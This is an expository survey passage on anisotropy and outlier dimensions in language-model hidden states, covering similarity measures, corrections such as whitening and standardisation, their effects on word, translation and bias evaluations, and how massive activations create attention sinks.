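Anisotropy can come from a mean offset, which is the same vector added to every activation vector. It can also come from a few coordinates that are much larger than the rest, or from a few dominant directions that each mix many coordinates. These sources can overlap. For example, dimension 667 of XLNet is an outlier dimension whose mean of 180 also creates an offset. In the last layer of multilingual BERT, by contrast, the offset is spread over many dimensions.

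Average cosine similarity equals the squared length of the mean unit vector, so it detects only the offset. Suppose dimension 667 were +180 on half of the tokens and −180 on the other half. It would still hold nearly all of each vector's squared magnitude, so nearly every pair of vectors would have a similarity close to +1 or −1. The average would be about 0, which by the usual measure means no anisotropy.

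Average cosine similarity can also make isotropic vectors look anisotropic. In the strict sense, vectors are isotropic if they vary equally in all directions, wherever their centre lies. A perfectly round cloud of points far from the origin meets this definition, but its average cosine similarity is close to 1. William Rudman and colleagues made this objection in 2022 and proposed a measure called IsoScore, which *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) uses alongside average cosine similarity.

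IsoScore starts from the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. Its eigenvalues λ₁ to λ_d are the variances along the principal axes. The original definition has several normalising steps, but they simplify to:

IsoScore = (P − 1) / (d − 1), where P = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

P is the principal-axis version of the participation ratio. The score is 1 when the variance is equal along all axes and 0 when all of it lies along one axis. Rotating or shifting all the points together does not change the score.

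Like that participation ratio, IsoScore doesn't detect an outlier dimension whose value never changes. If dimension 667 were 180 on every token and the other dimensions varied equally and independently, the average cosine would be about 0.99 and IsoScore would be about 1. So you can't tell which kind of anisotropy a model has from either number alone.

Models with the same average cosine can differ greatly in how many dimensions hold most of their variance. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, measured the average cosine of 5,000 random pairs of hidden states and counted the principal components needed to cover 98% of the variance. OPT-6.7B, a mostly English model from 2022, and Qwen3-8B, from 2025, both had an average cosine of 0.99, but covering 98% of the variance took 3,477 components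 in OPT-6.7B and two in Qwen3-8B.

Both models have 4,096 dimensions. Principal components are normally computed after subtracting the mean, so they don't reflect the offset. OPT-6.7B has a large offset but varies along most of its axes. Qwen3-8B also has a large offset, but nearly all of its variation lies along two directions. With at least 98% of the variance on two axes, its IsoScore would be below 0.001.

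Massive activations are a likely cause of such narrow variation. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) tracked six models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The variation collapsed into a few directions in the same layers where the beginning-of-sequence token developed massive activations. The paper identifies these activations as the main cause of the collapse.

A massive activation can dominate the variance while barely changing the average cosine of token pairs. If it occurs only at the first token of each 128-token sequence, fewer than 2% of random pairs include it. Averaging the tokens of each sentence, however, puts a share of the first token's huge value in every sentence vector. In LLaMA2-7B, a value of 2,622 at the first token would add about 87 to the average of a 30-token sentence, while a typical coordinate is around 0.2. A study that includes the first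 token in its sentence averages could therefore report severe anisotropy that ordinary tokens don't have.

Some dominant directions may instead reflect the structure of language. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) argue that syntax favours a low-dimensional organisation and that training amplifies its main directions. They repeatedly fitted small sets of directions to the activations during training, and these sets captured more of the gradient, the signal that updates the weights, than control sets of the same size. The result supports their account of which directions training reinforces, but it doesn't show how much of the anisotropy in hidden representations comes from syntax.

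### How far current models sit from the origin

*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) measures the offset directly by dividing the length of the mean vector by the average length of the individual vectors. This "mean-norm ratio" is close to 1 when one shared direction dominates and close to 0 when the vectors spread evenly around the origin. If all vectors have the same length, the square of the ratio equals the average cosine, so a ratio of 0.9 corresponds to an average cosine of 0.81.

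Adler, Byers and Crovella measured the offset in each layer of GPT-2 and Gemma-2 2B, a Google model from 2024, in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026). For each of the 1,000 most frequent entries in each model's vocabulary, they averaged the hidden representations over many contexts to get a centroid. The mean of all the centroids is the centre of the cloud. The last column of the table shows the average distance of a centroid from the centre, divided by the centre's distance from the origin.

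| Model and layer | Distance of the centre from the origin | Average distance of a centroid from the centre | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, embedding layer | 2.4 | 2.7 | 1.12 |
| GPT-2, layer 6 | 54.1 | 44.1 | 0.81 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 379.1 | 114.8 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2, embedding layer | 25.5 | 78.3 | 3.07 |
| Gemma-2, layer 12 | 96.2 | 64.7 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-2, layer 26 | 424.3 | 280.6 | 0.66 |

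If the centroids scatter around the centre in unrelated directions, a ratio of r gives an average cosine of roughly 1/(1 + r²). By this estimate, the average cosine is about 0.92 in the last layer of GPT-2 and 0.70 in the last layer of Gemma-2, but 0.10 in Gemma-2's embedding layer. So most of the anisotropy of frequent tokens in Gemma-2 develops after the embedding layer. Individual tokens would probably have a lower average cosine than centroids, because averaging removes the variation between contexts.

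These distances don't show whether the offset lies in a few dimensions. Adler and colleagues also counted the dimensions whose root mean square over the centroids exceeded 15 times the layer's median in at least one layer. They found 10 in GPT-2, 25 in Gemma-2 2B, 14 in Llama-3.1-8B and 53 in Qwen-3-14B, which is between 0.3% and 1.3% of each model's dimensions. They say that such dimensions underlie anisotropy, citing earlier work. Splitting each centre's squared length by dimension would test this directly for the newer models, but the paper doesn't report that split.

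The offset also matters outside interpretation. *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training* (Cao et al., 2026) reports that a common mean offset is the dominant part of anisotropy in language models. In training with 4-bit numbers, this offset causes the same kind of rounding damage as outlier features do in 8-bit formats.

### Does attention cause anisotropy?

An early explanation for the offset was that many tokens are rare in the training text, and training can repeatedly push their vectors in the same direction. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) argue in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* that this can't be the whole explanation and that attention itself tends to produce anisotropy.

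They first examined models that read characters or bytes instead of a large vocabulary of word pieces. All of these were substantially anisotropic in at least one layer, and the models that also predicted characters or bytes seemed even more so. They also tested three speech models, wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper, which had average cosines of at least 0.2 in every layer. Results for images were mixed. The transformer MiT was close to isotropic, and ViT, another transformer, had low average cosines in every layer. Most convolutional image networks, which don't use attention, were isotropic, although ResNet-50 was not.

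The group also checked whether the average cosine rises and falls with the length of the mean vector across layers. The two moved together in most models that use word pieces, but not in GPT-2, HuBERT or Whisper-base. These exceptions don't rule out an offset, because unit vectors with a high average cosine always have one. The length of the raw mean also depends on the overall scale of the activations, which changes between layers and can hide the relationship.

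To study the mechanism, Godey and colleagues added the same vector to every input of a single transformer block with random starting weights. The outputs were slightly more similar to each other than the inputs were, whatever the size of the added vector. Larger vectors made attention sharper, with more of the weight going to a few tokens.

They then followed one training run of MultiBERT, a set of retrained BERT models with published intermediate checkpoints. During training, the average query and the average key drifted toward the same direction in the first layers and toward opposite directions in the last. This drift increased the magnitude of their products, and attention became sharper. They suggest that training favours sharp attention and that a shared drift helps produce it.

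This mechanism is plausible, but the experiments don't establish whether a need for sharp attention creates the offset. The untrained block shows that an offset sharpens attention. Small offsets, however, had little effect on sharpness. MiT also uses attention but is close to isotropic, so "inherent" seems too strong.

Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, found that the large Pythia models have isotropic embedding spaces, and that training optimises the final LayerNorm for isotropy. They also found that anisotropic models do not develop during training as earlier theories predicted. If the large Pythia models are isotropic, neither attention nor ordinary language-model training makes anisotropy inevitable in a model's output.

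Earlier layers of Pythia can still be anisotropic. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) compared the last-token representations of 10,000 Wikipedia prompts and found an average cosine of around 0.8 across the layers of Pythia-6.9B. They left out the final layer because its LayerNorm changes the representations drastically. The two findings are compatible if the final LayerNorm removes an offset that the residual stream carries until then. Its learned weights could shrink the large dimensions, and its learned bias could cancel what remains.

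The same study's results for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B are probably better evidence against an inherent effect. Both models also use softmax attention, but their average cosine was only about 0.2 across the layers. Attention may encourage anisotropy, but it clearly doesn't determine how much there is. The 0.2 isn't directly comparable with the 0.99 of Qwen3-8B, because last tokens from separate prompts share less context than tokens from the same text. Schulte and Rügamer mention another study in which the similarity of tokens within one prompt rises through Llama's layers.

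### Does anisotropy harm performance?

Those who think anisotropy harms a model argue that if most vectors point the same way, the model has less room to separate meanings. *Shrink the longest* (2025) describes isotropy as favourable in theory and practice, with benefits for similarity tasks and training convergence. It also cites the "stolen probability effect". A language model scores each possible next token by multiplying that token's output vector with the final hidden representation. If all output vectors point in similar directions, a short one can score below longer ones in every context, so the model can never give that token a high probability.

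Attempts to improve models by making them more isotropic have been less successful than this argument implies. Earlier work reported small gains from such corrections, but *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* (2021) questions their usefulness. One explanation is that transformer representations form clusters that are already fairly isotropic internally, so a model may be able to represent enough distinctions even when the space as a whole looks anisotropic.

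Full isotropy is also an odd goal for a classifier, because separating classes into distinct clusters can require anisotropy. The centres of ten classes, for example, span at most nine dimensions. If the classes are compact and far apart, most of the variance must lie in those nine dimensions, however large the space is.

*Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) treats some anisotropy as useful. It introduces a training penalty, based on a variant of IsoScore, that can push a model towards isotropy or away from it. Holmström and colleagues report that this work found that reducing isotropy during fine-tuning can improve performance. When the penalty encouraged isotropy in ALBERT, BERT and DistilBERT, mainly the early layers changed, while later layers stayed highly anisotropic. The paper takes this as evidence that outlier dimensions in the last layers are crucial to the model's decisions.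 That inference is uncertain because the penalty pooled tokens from all layers, so training may have changed the layers that were easiest to change.

Comparisons between finished models don't settle the question either. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) examined effective rank, which estimates how many directions a set of vectors uses. Larger training batches consistently raised effective rank but didn't always improve performance. Lower weight decay, which penalises large weights less, reduced effective rank but had inconsistent effects on performance. A link between geometry and performance could therefore come from training settings that affect both.

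The evidence of harm is stronger when researchers compare the vectors directly. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) used cosine similarities to compare how 12 small models arrange emotions. The base version of Gemma-3 1B had an average cosine of 0.997, and its arrangement correlated with those of the other 11 models at only 0.17 to 0.25. The instruction-tuned version had an average of 0.982 and correlated with the other models, excluding its own base version, at 0.53 to 0.63. Its average cosine was six times as far from 1 as the base version's (0.018 compared with 0.003).

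The paper attributes the base model's low correlations to measurement error, not to an unusual representation of emotion. The comparison can't fully separate these explanations, since instruction tuning may have changed both how the model represents emotions and how anisotropic its activations are.

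## How do outlier dimensions distort measures of meaning?

Researchers often use the cosine similarity of two hidden representations to measure how close two words or sentences are in meaning. This measure can still be useful when the average similarity is high. If every score were 0.5 too high, for example, related pairs would still score above unrelated ones. Semantic distortion is a worse problem. It occurs when a score reflects a few large dimensions instead of the meaning that the other dimensions carry.

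### One large dimension in two vectors

Take two vectors, x and y, with a large value of the same sign in one dimension. Let s be that dimension's squared share in x, let t be its squared share in y, and let c be the cosine similarity of everything else. When x has length 1, its large coordinate has magnitude √s and the rest of the vector has length √(1 − s). For y, the corresponding lengths are √t and √(1 − t). The large coordinates multiply to √(st), and the dot product of the remaining parts is √(1 − s) · √(1 − t) · c. The full similarity is the sum:

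cosine = √(st) + √((1 − s)(1 − t)) · c

If the large values have opposite signs, the first term is negative.

An unrelated pair with s = t = 0.9 and c = 0 scores 0.90. A related pair with s = 0.9, t = 0.5 and c = 0.8 scores 0.67 + 0.18, or about 0.85, so the unrelated pair looks more similar. Even with c = 1, which means that the two vectors point in the same direction outside the large dimension, the related pair would score only 0.894.

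*Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) explains why, in image models, outlier tokens from different images have a high cosine similarity, while ordinary tokens have a low one. As the value in a shared coordinate becomes extreme, two vectors converge on the same direction, whatever their other coordinates contain.

### When the order of the scores changes

If the large dimension has the same share s in every vector, the formula becomes s + (1 − s)c. The score rises steadily with c, so pairs are ranked correctly, but the scores fall in a narrow range. At s = 0.9, all pairs from unrelated to identical score between 0.90 and 1.00.

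Compression still causes problems when a program rounds the scores or applies a fixed cut-off such as "similar above 0.8". At the 98.6% share worked out earlier for XLNet, the scores span only 0.014 as c goes from 0 to 1. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 has steps of about 0.004 just below 1, so a score stored in it could take only four or five different values.

When the share varies between vectors, as in the example of the related pair, the ranking of cosine scores can change. Timkey and van Schijndel argue that a large but roughly constant activation only adds a constant to the cosine, but this is true only if the length of the rest of the vector is also steady. A dimension that equals 3 on every token has a share of 0.9 when the rest of the vector has length 1, and 0.5 when the rest has length 3. These are the shares in the example above, so a dimension that never changes can still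 alter the ranking.

Euclidean distance behaves differently because it subtracts one vector from the other. A dimension with the same value in every vector cancels out exactly, but one with high variance can still dominate the distance.

### What happens without the largest dimension

Timkey and van Schijndel measured how much of the variation in cosine scores comes from the largest dimensions. They took the random token pairs they had used to measure anisotropy, deleted the dimension that contributed most to the average similarity, and recomputed the scores. The squared correlation between the original and new scores is the proportion of variance in the original scores that the remaining dimensions explain. If the deleted dimension only added a constant to every score, this proportion would be near 100%.

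| Model and layer | Top dimension's share of the average similarity | Variance explained without it | Variance explained without the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet, layer 5 | 70.0% | 90.3% | 89.6% |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 97.3% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 88.4% | 4.6% | 4.8% |
| BERT, layer 12 | 68.6% | 21.3% | 21.4% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 66.3% | 56.6% | 30.1% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 76.3% | 81.9% | 23.2% |
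| Word2Vec | 3.1% | 99.8% | 99.3% |

In the last layer of XLNet, all but one of the 768 dimensions together explain only 2.8% of the variance in similarity between token pairs. In layer 11 of BERT, they explain 4.6%. Ranking token pairs by similarity in these layers therefore mostly ranks them by a single dimension.

A dimension that contributes heavily to the average similarity may have little effect on the differences between similarity scores. In layer 5 of XLNet, one dimension supplies 70% of the average, yet removing it hardly changes the scores. In the last layer of GPT-2, the top dimension supplies 76% of the average, but the next two affect the differences much more. An anisotropy score therefore doesn't measure how badly a layer's similarity rankings are distorted.

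The same test with Euclidean distance supports the distinction between steady and varying outliers. In BERT's last layer, deleting the highest-variance dimension left 99% of the variance in distances, while deleting the top contributor to cosine left only 21% of the variance in cosines. In layer 9 of GPT-2, deleting one dimension left 99% of the variance in distances, but deleting three left 0.2%. Switching from cosine to distance would probably help in that layer of BERT but very little in that layer of GPT-2.

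To see what the dominant dimensions track, Timkey and van Schijndel plotted the highest-variance dimension of each layer for 10,000 Wikipedia tokens. Its values often distinguished the first token of the input, or full stops, from other tokens. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, tokens in first position had an average cosine similarity above 0.99 with each other. For tokens elsewhere, the average was 0.623 in GPT-2 and 0.564 in RoBERTa. Two unrelated words would therefore look like near-synonyms by cosine similarity if each began a text.

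### Comparing the scores with human ratings

Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether the smaller dimensions hold better information about meaning by comparing model similarities with human ratings. The ratings came from RG65, WS353, SimLex999 and SimVerb3500, four datasets in which people rated how similar or related pairs of words are. They excluded words with too few examples, which left 1,894 words and 4,577 pairs. They built one vector for each word by averaging its representations over 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences. For every layer, they then computed the rank correlation between the model's similarities and the ratings, and averaged it over the four datasets.

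Earlier work found that the last layers of BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and XLNet matched human ratings barely or not at all. Researchers took this as a sign that late layers specialise in the training task and lose general information about words. After correction, the late layers matched human ratings about as well as the middle layers, and sometimes better, which showed that they had kept this information and cosine similarity had obscured it.

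The test covers the meaning of single words averaged over many contexts. This averaging removes much of the variation between positions, so scores for individual tokens could be worse than these results suggest.

### Corrections and where they fail

#### Centring

Centring subtracts the corpus mean μ from every vector, giving x − μ. This completely removes a constant outlier, along with any offset that many dimensions share. It substantially improved results for most models in the human-rating test.

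Subtracting the mean failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, because it doesn't change how much a dimension varies. Suppose dimension 667 of XLNet has a standard deviation of 20 around its mean of 180. After centring, it would still account for almost half of the total variance.

Centring can also turn an outlier into a measure of sentence length. Averaging a sentence's token vectors dilutes a massive activation at the first token, and dilutes it more in longer sentences. The affected dimension makes all sentences look alike until centring removes what they share, after which it mostly separates short sentences from long ones. Leaving the first token out of the average avoids the problem.

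Some software subtracts the mean of each vector's own coordinates instead of the corpus mean, which turns cosine similarity into Pearson correlation. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested this on 19 text encoders (models that turn a text into one vector). The subtraction changed agreement with human labels by at most 0.0002.

#### Standardisation

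Standardisation subtracts each dimension's mean and divides by its standard deviation, zⱼ = (xⱼ − μⱼ)/σⱼ. All dimensions then have the same variance, so none can dominate on average. Standardisation was the most successful correction in the human-rating test and improved results at every layer except the early layers of BERT.

Standardisation's guarantee holds on average over the corpus, not for each token. If a value is enormous on one token in n and constant on the others, standardisation turns it into √(n − 1), however large it was. In a sequence of 4,096 tokens, that is about 64. If two of a model's 4,096 dimensions behave this way at the first token and the rest have ordinary values, those two still hold about two thirds of that token's squared magnitude. On all other tokens, the ordinary variation in those two dimensions shrinks to almost nothing. For massive activations, it is therefore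 better to set aside the affected tokens before computing the means and standard deviations.

Standardisation rescales each dimension separately, so it leaves a dominant direction in place if that direction combines many dimensions. It also magnifies dimensions that vary little and may hold mostly noise.

#### Removing principal components

"All-but-the-top", a method that Mu and Viswanath proposed in 2018 for static word vectors, removes directions that combine several coordinates. It subtracts the corpus mean, finds the directions of greatest variance, and deletes each vector's component along the first few. Mu and Viswanath suggest removing one direction for every hundred dimensions, or about seven in a 768-dimensional model.

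The method was generally effective in the human-rating test, but the results depended heavily on how many directions were removed. In the last layer of RoBERTa, removing seven left a poor correlation with the ratings, while removing only one gave a better result. In the last layer of GPT-2, no number helped significantly. Parupudi found that removing up to ten directions improved GPT-2, but that test used sentence pairs instead of single words, so the best number may also depend on the task. The leading directions can also contain meaning, and removing them then makes the results worse.

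#### Whitening

Whitening rescales all principal directions instead of deleting some of them. ZCA whitening, a common version, starts from the covariance matrix Σ and computes:

z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

ZCA whitening rotates the centred vectors onto their principal axes, divides by the standard deviation along each axis, and rotates them back. The resulting vectors have equal variance in every direction, so their dimensions are uncorrelated. Of all transformations with this property, ZCA changes the original vectors least.

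Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, found that whitening the last layer of GPT-2 raised its rank correlation with human ratings from 0.263 to 0.620 on the word pairs of WordSim-353, and from 0.097 to 0.411 on SimLex-999. BERT also improved on words, but its correlation fell from 0.633 to 0.578 on STS-B, a set of rated sentence pairs. Two sentence encoders trained to spread their vectors out also lost 0.03 to 0.06 on STS-B. Ono and colleagues suggest that the Wikipedia text used to estimate the covariance matrix Σ may not match those encoders' training data. Whitening may also hurt because it gives directions with almost no variance the same weight as the most informative ones.

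Whitening needs many samples because it estimates a variance for every direction. Ono and colleagues used up to 100,000 per model. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) uses 600 hidden states per layer to compute a whitened cosine between a reasoning direction and a safety direction. After centring, 600 samples can vary in at most 599 directions. In a model with thousands of dimensions, the estimated variance in all other directions comes only from a constant, 0.001, added to keep the calculation stable. The reported values, which fall from 0.47 in the first layer to about −0.23 in some late layers, could therefore depend noticeably on that constant.

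#### Rank correlation

Spearman's rank correlation needs no corpus. It ranks the coordinates of each vector from smallest to largest and correlates the two sets of ranks. In vectors of 768 values, a coordinate that is the largest in both adds about 0.004 to the result, however large it is.

Using ranks instead of raw values improved agreement with human ratings in every layer of all four models, though often less than standardisation or removing principal components did. Ranks discard information about how large the ordinary values are. They also don't remove an offset spread over many dimensions, as in the last layer of multilingual BERT, because those dimensions tend to have similar ranks on every token.

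#### Dropping dimensions

Setting the largest dimensions to zero is the simplest correction, and it works best when the outliers are few and the same on every input. But it discards whatever those dimensions encode, and it requires choosing how many to drop. Hämmerl and colleagues tried it on multilingual models.

### Finding translations

The main task was Tatoeba, in which a program must find the English translation of a sentence in one of 36 languages from about 1,000 candidates. The program averages the layer 8 token vectors in each sentence, then picks the candidate whose average has the highest cosine similarity to that of the original sentence. The table also includes S-BERT, a multilingual encoder fine-tuned on translated sentence pairs.

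| Model and correction | Average cosine of random pairs | Correct translations |
|---|---|---|
| XLM-R, unchanged | 0.92 | 50.4% |
| XLM-R without dimension 588 | – | 53.0% |
| XLM-R without 18 large dimensions | 0.47 | 60.1% |
| XLM-R, whitened | about 0 | 70.0% |
| Multilingual BERT, unchanged | 0.73 | 37.5% |
| Multilingual BERT, whitened | about 0 | 45.1% |
| Multilingual S-BERT, unchanged | 0.35 | 85.2% |
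| Multilingual S-BERT, whitened | about 0 | 87.4% |

Dimension 588 accounts for most of XLM-R's average similarity in this layer, yet removing it raises the score by less than three percentage points. Removing 18 large dimensions raises it by ten points, and whitening by twenty, so the most visible outlier caused only a small part of the errors. Removing the leading principal components separately within clusters of sentences scored 69.0%, about the same as whitening.

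The gains may be somewhat overstated, because Hämmerl and colleagues chose the 18 dimensions and computed the whitening from the same sentences they tested on. Removing dimensions also helped less reliably on BUCC, a task in which many sentences have no matching translation. Removing dimension 306 lowered XLM-R's BUCC score from 59.1 to 58.0.

No correction raised performance close to S-BERT's, because rescaling the space doesn't fully bring sentences from different languages together. In plots of XLM-R's sentence vectors, for example, Arabic and English sentences occupy almost separate regions. The corrections helped S-BERT little on Tatoeba and made it worse at rating sentence similarity. On Arabic–English pairs, its correlation with human scores fell from 0.772 to 0.745 after whitening, while XLM-R's rose from 0.114 to 0.355.

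### Tests for social bias

Distorted similarities can also change a study's conclusions. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) measures whether one group of words is closer than another to a set of attributes, such as pleasant rather than unpleasant words. It averages cosine similarities and reports a standardised difference between the groups. Ono and colleagues ran ten such tests on seven models, before and after whitening.

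After whitening, 12 of the 70 results lost statistical significance and 10 gained it. In GPT-2, the original vectors associated weapons with pleasant words more strongly than they did musical instruments, with a difference of −0.87. After whitening, instruments had the stronger association, with a difference of 1.05. People very reliably find instruments more pleasant than weapons, so the corrected result is much more believable.

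Eight of the twelve disappearances occurred in the race tests, where it's harder to say which version is right because there is no equally obvious answer to check against. The number of changes also doesn't follow anisotropy closely. RoBERTa, with an average cosine of 0.954, had one changed result out of ten, while Word2Vec, with an average of 0.059, had three. Some of the changes are therefore probably effects of whitening itself rather than corrections of a distorted space.

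### Comparing whole models

Researchers also use similarity scores to compare one network with another, or with a brain. Representational similarity analysis takes a set of inputs, computes the similarity of every pair inside each system, and then correlates the two lists of similarities. If the same pairs are similar in both systems, the correlation is high, even when the systems have different numbers of dimensions.

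Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, showed that a strong signal can hide a weaker one that matters just as much. They trained small networks on 32 binary inputs to answer two questions. The easy question was whether a certain input was 1, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks answered both perfectly on new data, but the answer to the easy question explained over 50% of the variance in the last layer before the output, and the answer to the hard one only about 5%.

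Part of the gap comes from the order of learning. When the networks learned the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated. The gap also exists partly because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways, each with a different pattern of activity.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe how this distorts representational similarity analysis. Networks that computed both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to networks that computed only the easy one, and very different from networks that computed only the hard one. Networks trained only on the hard task didn't even look particularly similar to each other. A researcher relying on the analysis would conclude that the two-feature networks ignore the hard feature, although they compute it without error.

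The easy feature affected most of the units in the layer, so these were not outlier dimensions. Standardising each unit would probably not have removed the imbalance. The experiment still shows that the general problem is the link between variance and influence on the score, and that an outlier dimension is just one way for a signal to get too much of both.

In large language models, outliers can distort such comparisons more directly. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a popular measure that compares two matrices of activations, X and Y, with one row per input and centred columns:

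CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. If a single dimension in each matrix holds nearly all of that matrix's variance, CKA reduces to the squared correlation between those two dimensions. Two models could then score near 1 because their outliers are large on the same tokens, or near 0 because their outliers differ, whatever the thousands of other dimensions contain.

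*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, at middle layers, CKA and a related method based on rotation gave untrained models with random weights higher similarity scores than trained ones. The paper attributes this to a few dimensions with very large values, which dominate the trained representations more than the random ones.

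Researchers have started to correct for this routinely. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) compares a model's activations on clean and altered text. Before computing CKA, it removes from both sets the five dimensions with the highest variance on the clean text. Because the selection uses only the clean text, the alteration can't influence which dimensions are removed.

In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) study DeepSeek-V3 without using CKA. They clip all activations to the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles, then check whether the nearest neighbours in one set of sentences are also close in the other. They note that distances, unlike cosines, don't change when every vector is shifted by the same amount. Their own measurements lose this advantage because they first scale every vector to length 1, and distances between unit vectors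 rank neighbours in the same order as cosine similarity.

### Does correction still help current models?

The distortion depends mainly on whether the model was trained to produce comparable vectors. Parupudi tested 19 encoders on sentence pairs from seven datasets, using 19 similarity measures. The encoders included both dedicated embedding models, trained for search and similarity, and ordinary language models such as Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B.

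Parupudi grouped the encoders by how much of their total variance was in the highest-variance dimension. In nine "crowded" encoders, this share was above 1%, reaching 15% in Qwen2.5-7B and 41% in GPT-2. For these encoders, rank correlation agreed with the human labels better than cosine similarity did, by 0.053 on average. For the ten well-spread encoders, no alternative beat cosine similarity by a useful margin.

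Removing the top ten principal directions raised cosine's average score on the crowded encoders from 0.324 to 0.417 and cut the best alternative measures' advantage over cosine by 87%. Removing ten random directions cut that advantage by only 10%, so the benefit comes from removing the dominant directions, not from having fewer dimensions. On the well-spread encoders, removing the top ten lowered cosine's score by 0.014.

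The results also fit the difference between a constant offset and a varying outlier. In the embedding model E5-large, the largest dimension holds only 0.2% of the variance and cosine works as well as any alternative, even though random sentences have an average cosine of 0.696, which looks badly anisotropic. Training with a cosine objective usually produces such a space but doesn't guarantee it, since E5-Mistral-7B had this training and is still crowded.

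Correction is thus worth trying on a language model's raw hidden states, which interpretability researchers usually study, but it is mostly pointless for a good embedding model. It does not replace training, since the well-spread encoders averaged 0.602 without correction. The newest general models in Parupudi's test are from 2024, but there is reason to expect some later ones to respond the same way. Holmström and colleagues found nearly all the variance of Qwen3-8B in two directions, a more extreme concentration than the one-dimension shares in Parupudi's crowded group.

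Vectors can still have misleading nearest neighbours after outlier dimensions are corrected. In *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025) studied hubs, which are points that appear among the nearest neighbours of many others. In high-dimensional spaces, most distances are nearly equal, so a point slightly closer to the centre can become a near neighbour of many others without being similar to any of them. Nielsen and colleagues found such hubs when they compared the internal vectors of five language models, including Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Hubs can arise even when all dimensions have equal variance, so standardising or whitening the vectors may not remove them, and the researchers recommend separate methods for reducing them.

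## What do the large values do inside the model?

Standardisation and similar corrections change only the researcher's copy of the vectors, while the model still computes with the large values. Researchers test what those values do by ablation, which means setting a value inside a running model to zero, or to its average, and measuring how the output changes. Results range from no visible effect to complete collapse, partly because the experiments remove different kinds of outlier at different depths.

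Massive activations have the best-understood role: they help to turn the tokens that have them into attention sinks.

### From a massive activation to an attention sink

An attention block in a Llama model reads a token's vector only after RMSNorm has divided it by its root mean square. For the LLaMA2-7B first token from the earlier worked example, with magnitudes of 2,622 and 1,547 in two dimensions and 0.2 in the rest, the divisor is:

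RMS = √(9,268,257 / 4,096) ≈ 47.6

After normalization, an ordinary value of 0.2 becomes about 0.004, while the massive activations become 55.1 and 32.5. If every coordinate were 0.2, the divisor would be 0.2 and each value would become 1. The massive activations therefore shrink the other coordinates about 240-fold, so the information in them has almost no effect on the block.

Normalisation also makes different tokens look the same. At the first full stop, the two massive activations are only about 802 and 477, but the divisor is about 14.6, so they become 55.0 and 32.7, almost exactly the first token's values. Normalisation preserves only the ratio between the massive dimensions, which is nearly fixed. Sun, Canziani and colleagues confirmed the effect in Llama 2 7B. The vectors of tokens that develop massive activations varied before those activations appeared, but afterwards their cosine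 similarity approached 1.

The key of such a token is then nearly constant too. The key matrix multiplies each coordinate by its own row of weights and adds up the results. With only two coordinates, a and b, of any size, the sum reduces to:

key ≈ x̄ₐ · wₐ + x̄_b · w_b

Here x̄ₐ and x̄_b are the normalised massive activations, and wₐ and w_b are the matching rows of the key matrix. None of these depends much on the text. (The formula omits the rotation Llama applies to keys and queries to encode position.) Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that these keys typically occupy only one or two dimensions of the space available to a head.

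A constant key creates an attention sink only in heads where the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to it than to the keys of other ordinary tokens. In the remaining heads, attention follows the content of the text.

Sun and colleagues found that in LLaMA2-7B, many attention scores between ordinary tokens were negative, while scores with the massive-activation tokens were slightly positive. Softmax turns this gap into a large difference in weight. For example, if 100 ordinary tokens each scored −5 and one massive-activation token scored 1, the ordinary tokens would contribute 100 × e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.67 to the softmax total and the massive-activation token would contribute e¹ ≈ 2.72. The massive-activation token would therefore receive about 80% of the attention.

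The timing fits this account. In LLaMA2-7B, attention concentrates on these tokens from layer 3 onwards, right after their massive activations appear. The sink also appears at positions other than the first when massive activations occur there. In a copyright notice that Sun and colleagues fed to LLaMA2-70B, a token "2" had massive activations and attracted much of the attention.

### What the sink changes in the attention output

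A sink receives a lot of attention but adds little to the output, because its value vector is usually smaller than those of other tokens. To measure what sinks add, Sun and colleagues split the attention output in LLaMA2-7B into the part from sink tokens and the part from all other tokens. For the input "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", the sink tokens added nearly the same vector at every later position. Other inputs produced very similar vectors in the same layer. They concluded that the sink acts as a bias, a constant that the model adds regardless of the text.

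The sink also reduces the contributions of other tokens. In the illustration above, the 100 ordinary tokens share 20% of the weight. Without the sink they would share all of it, and their combined contribution would be five times as large. A head can therefore reduce its own output when no earlier token is relevant.

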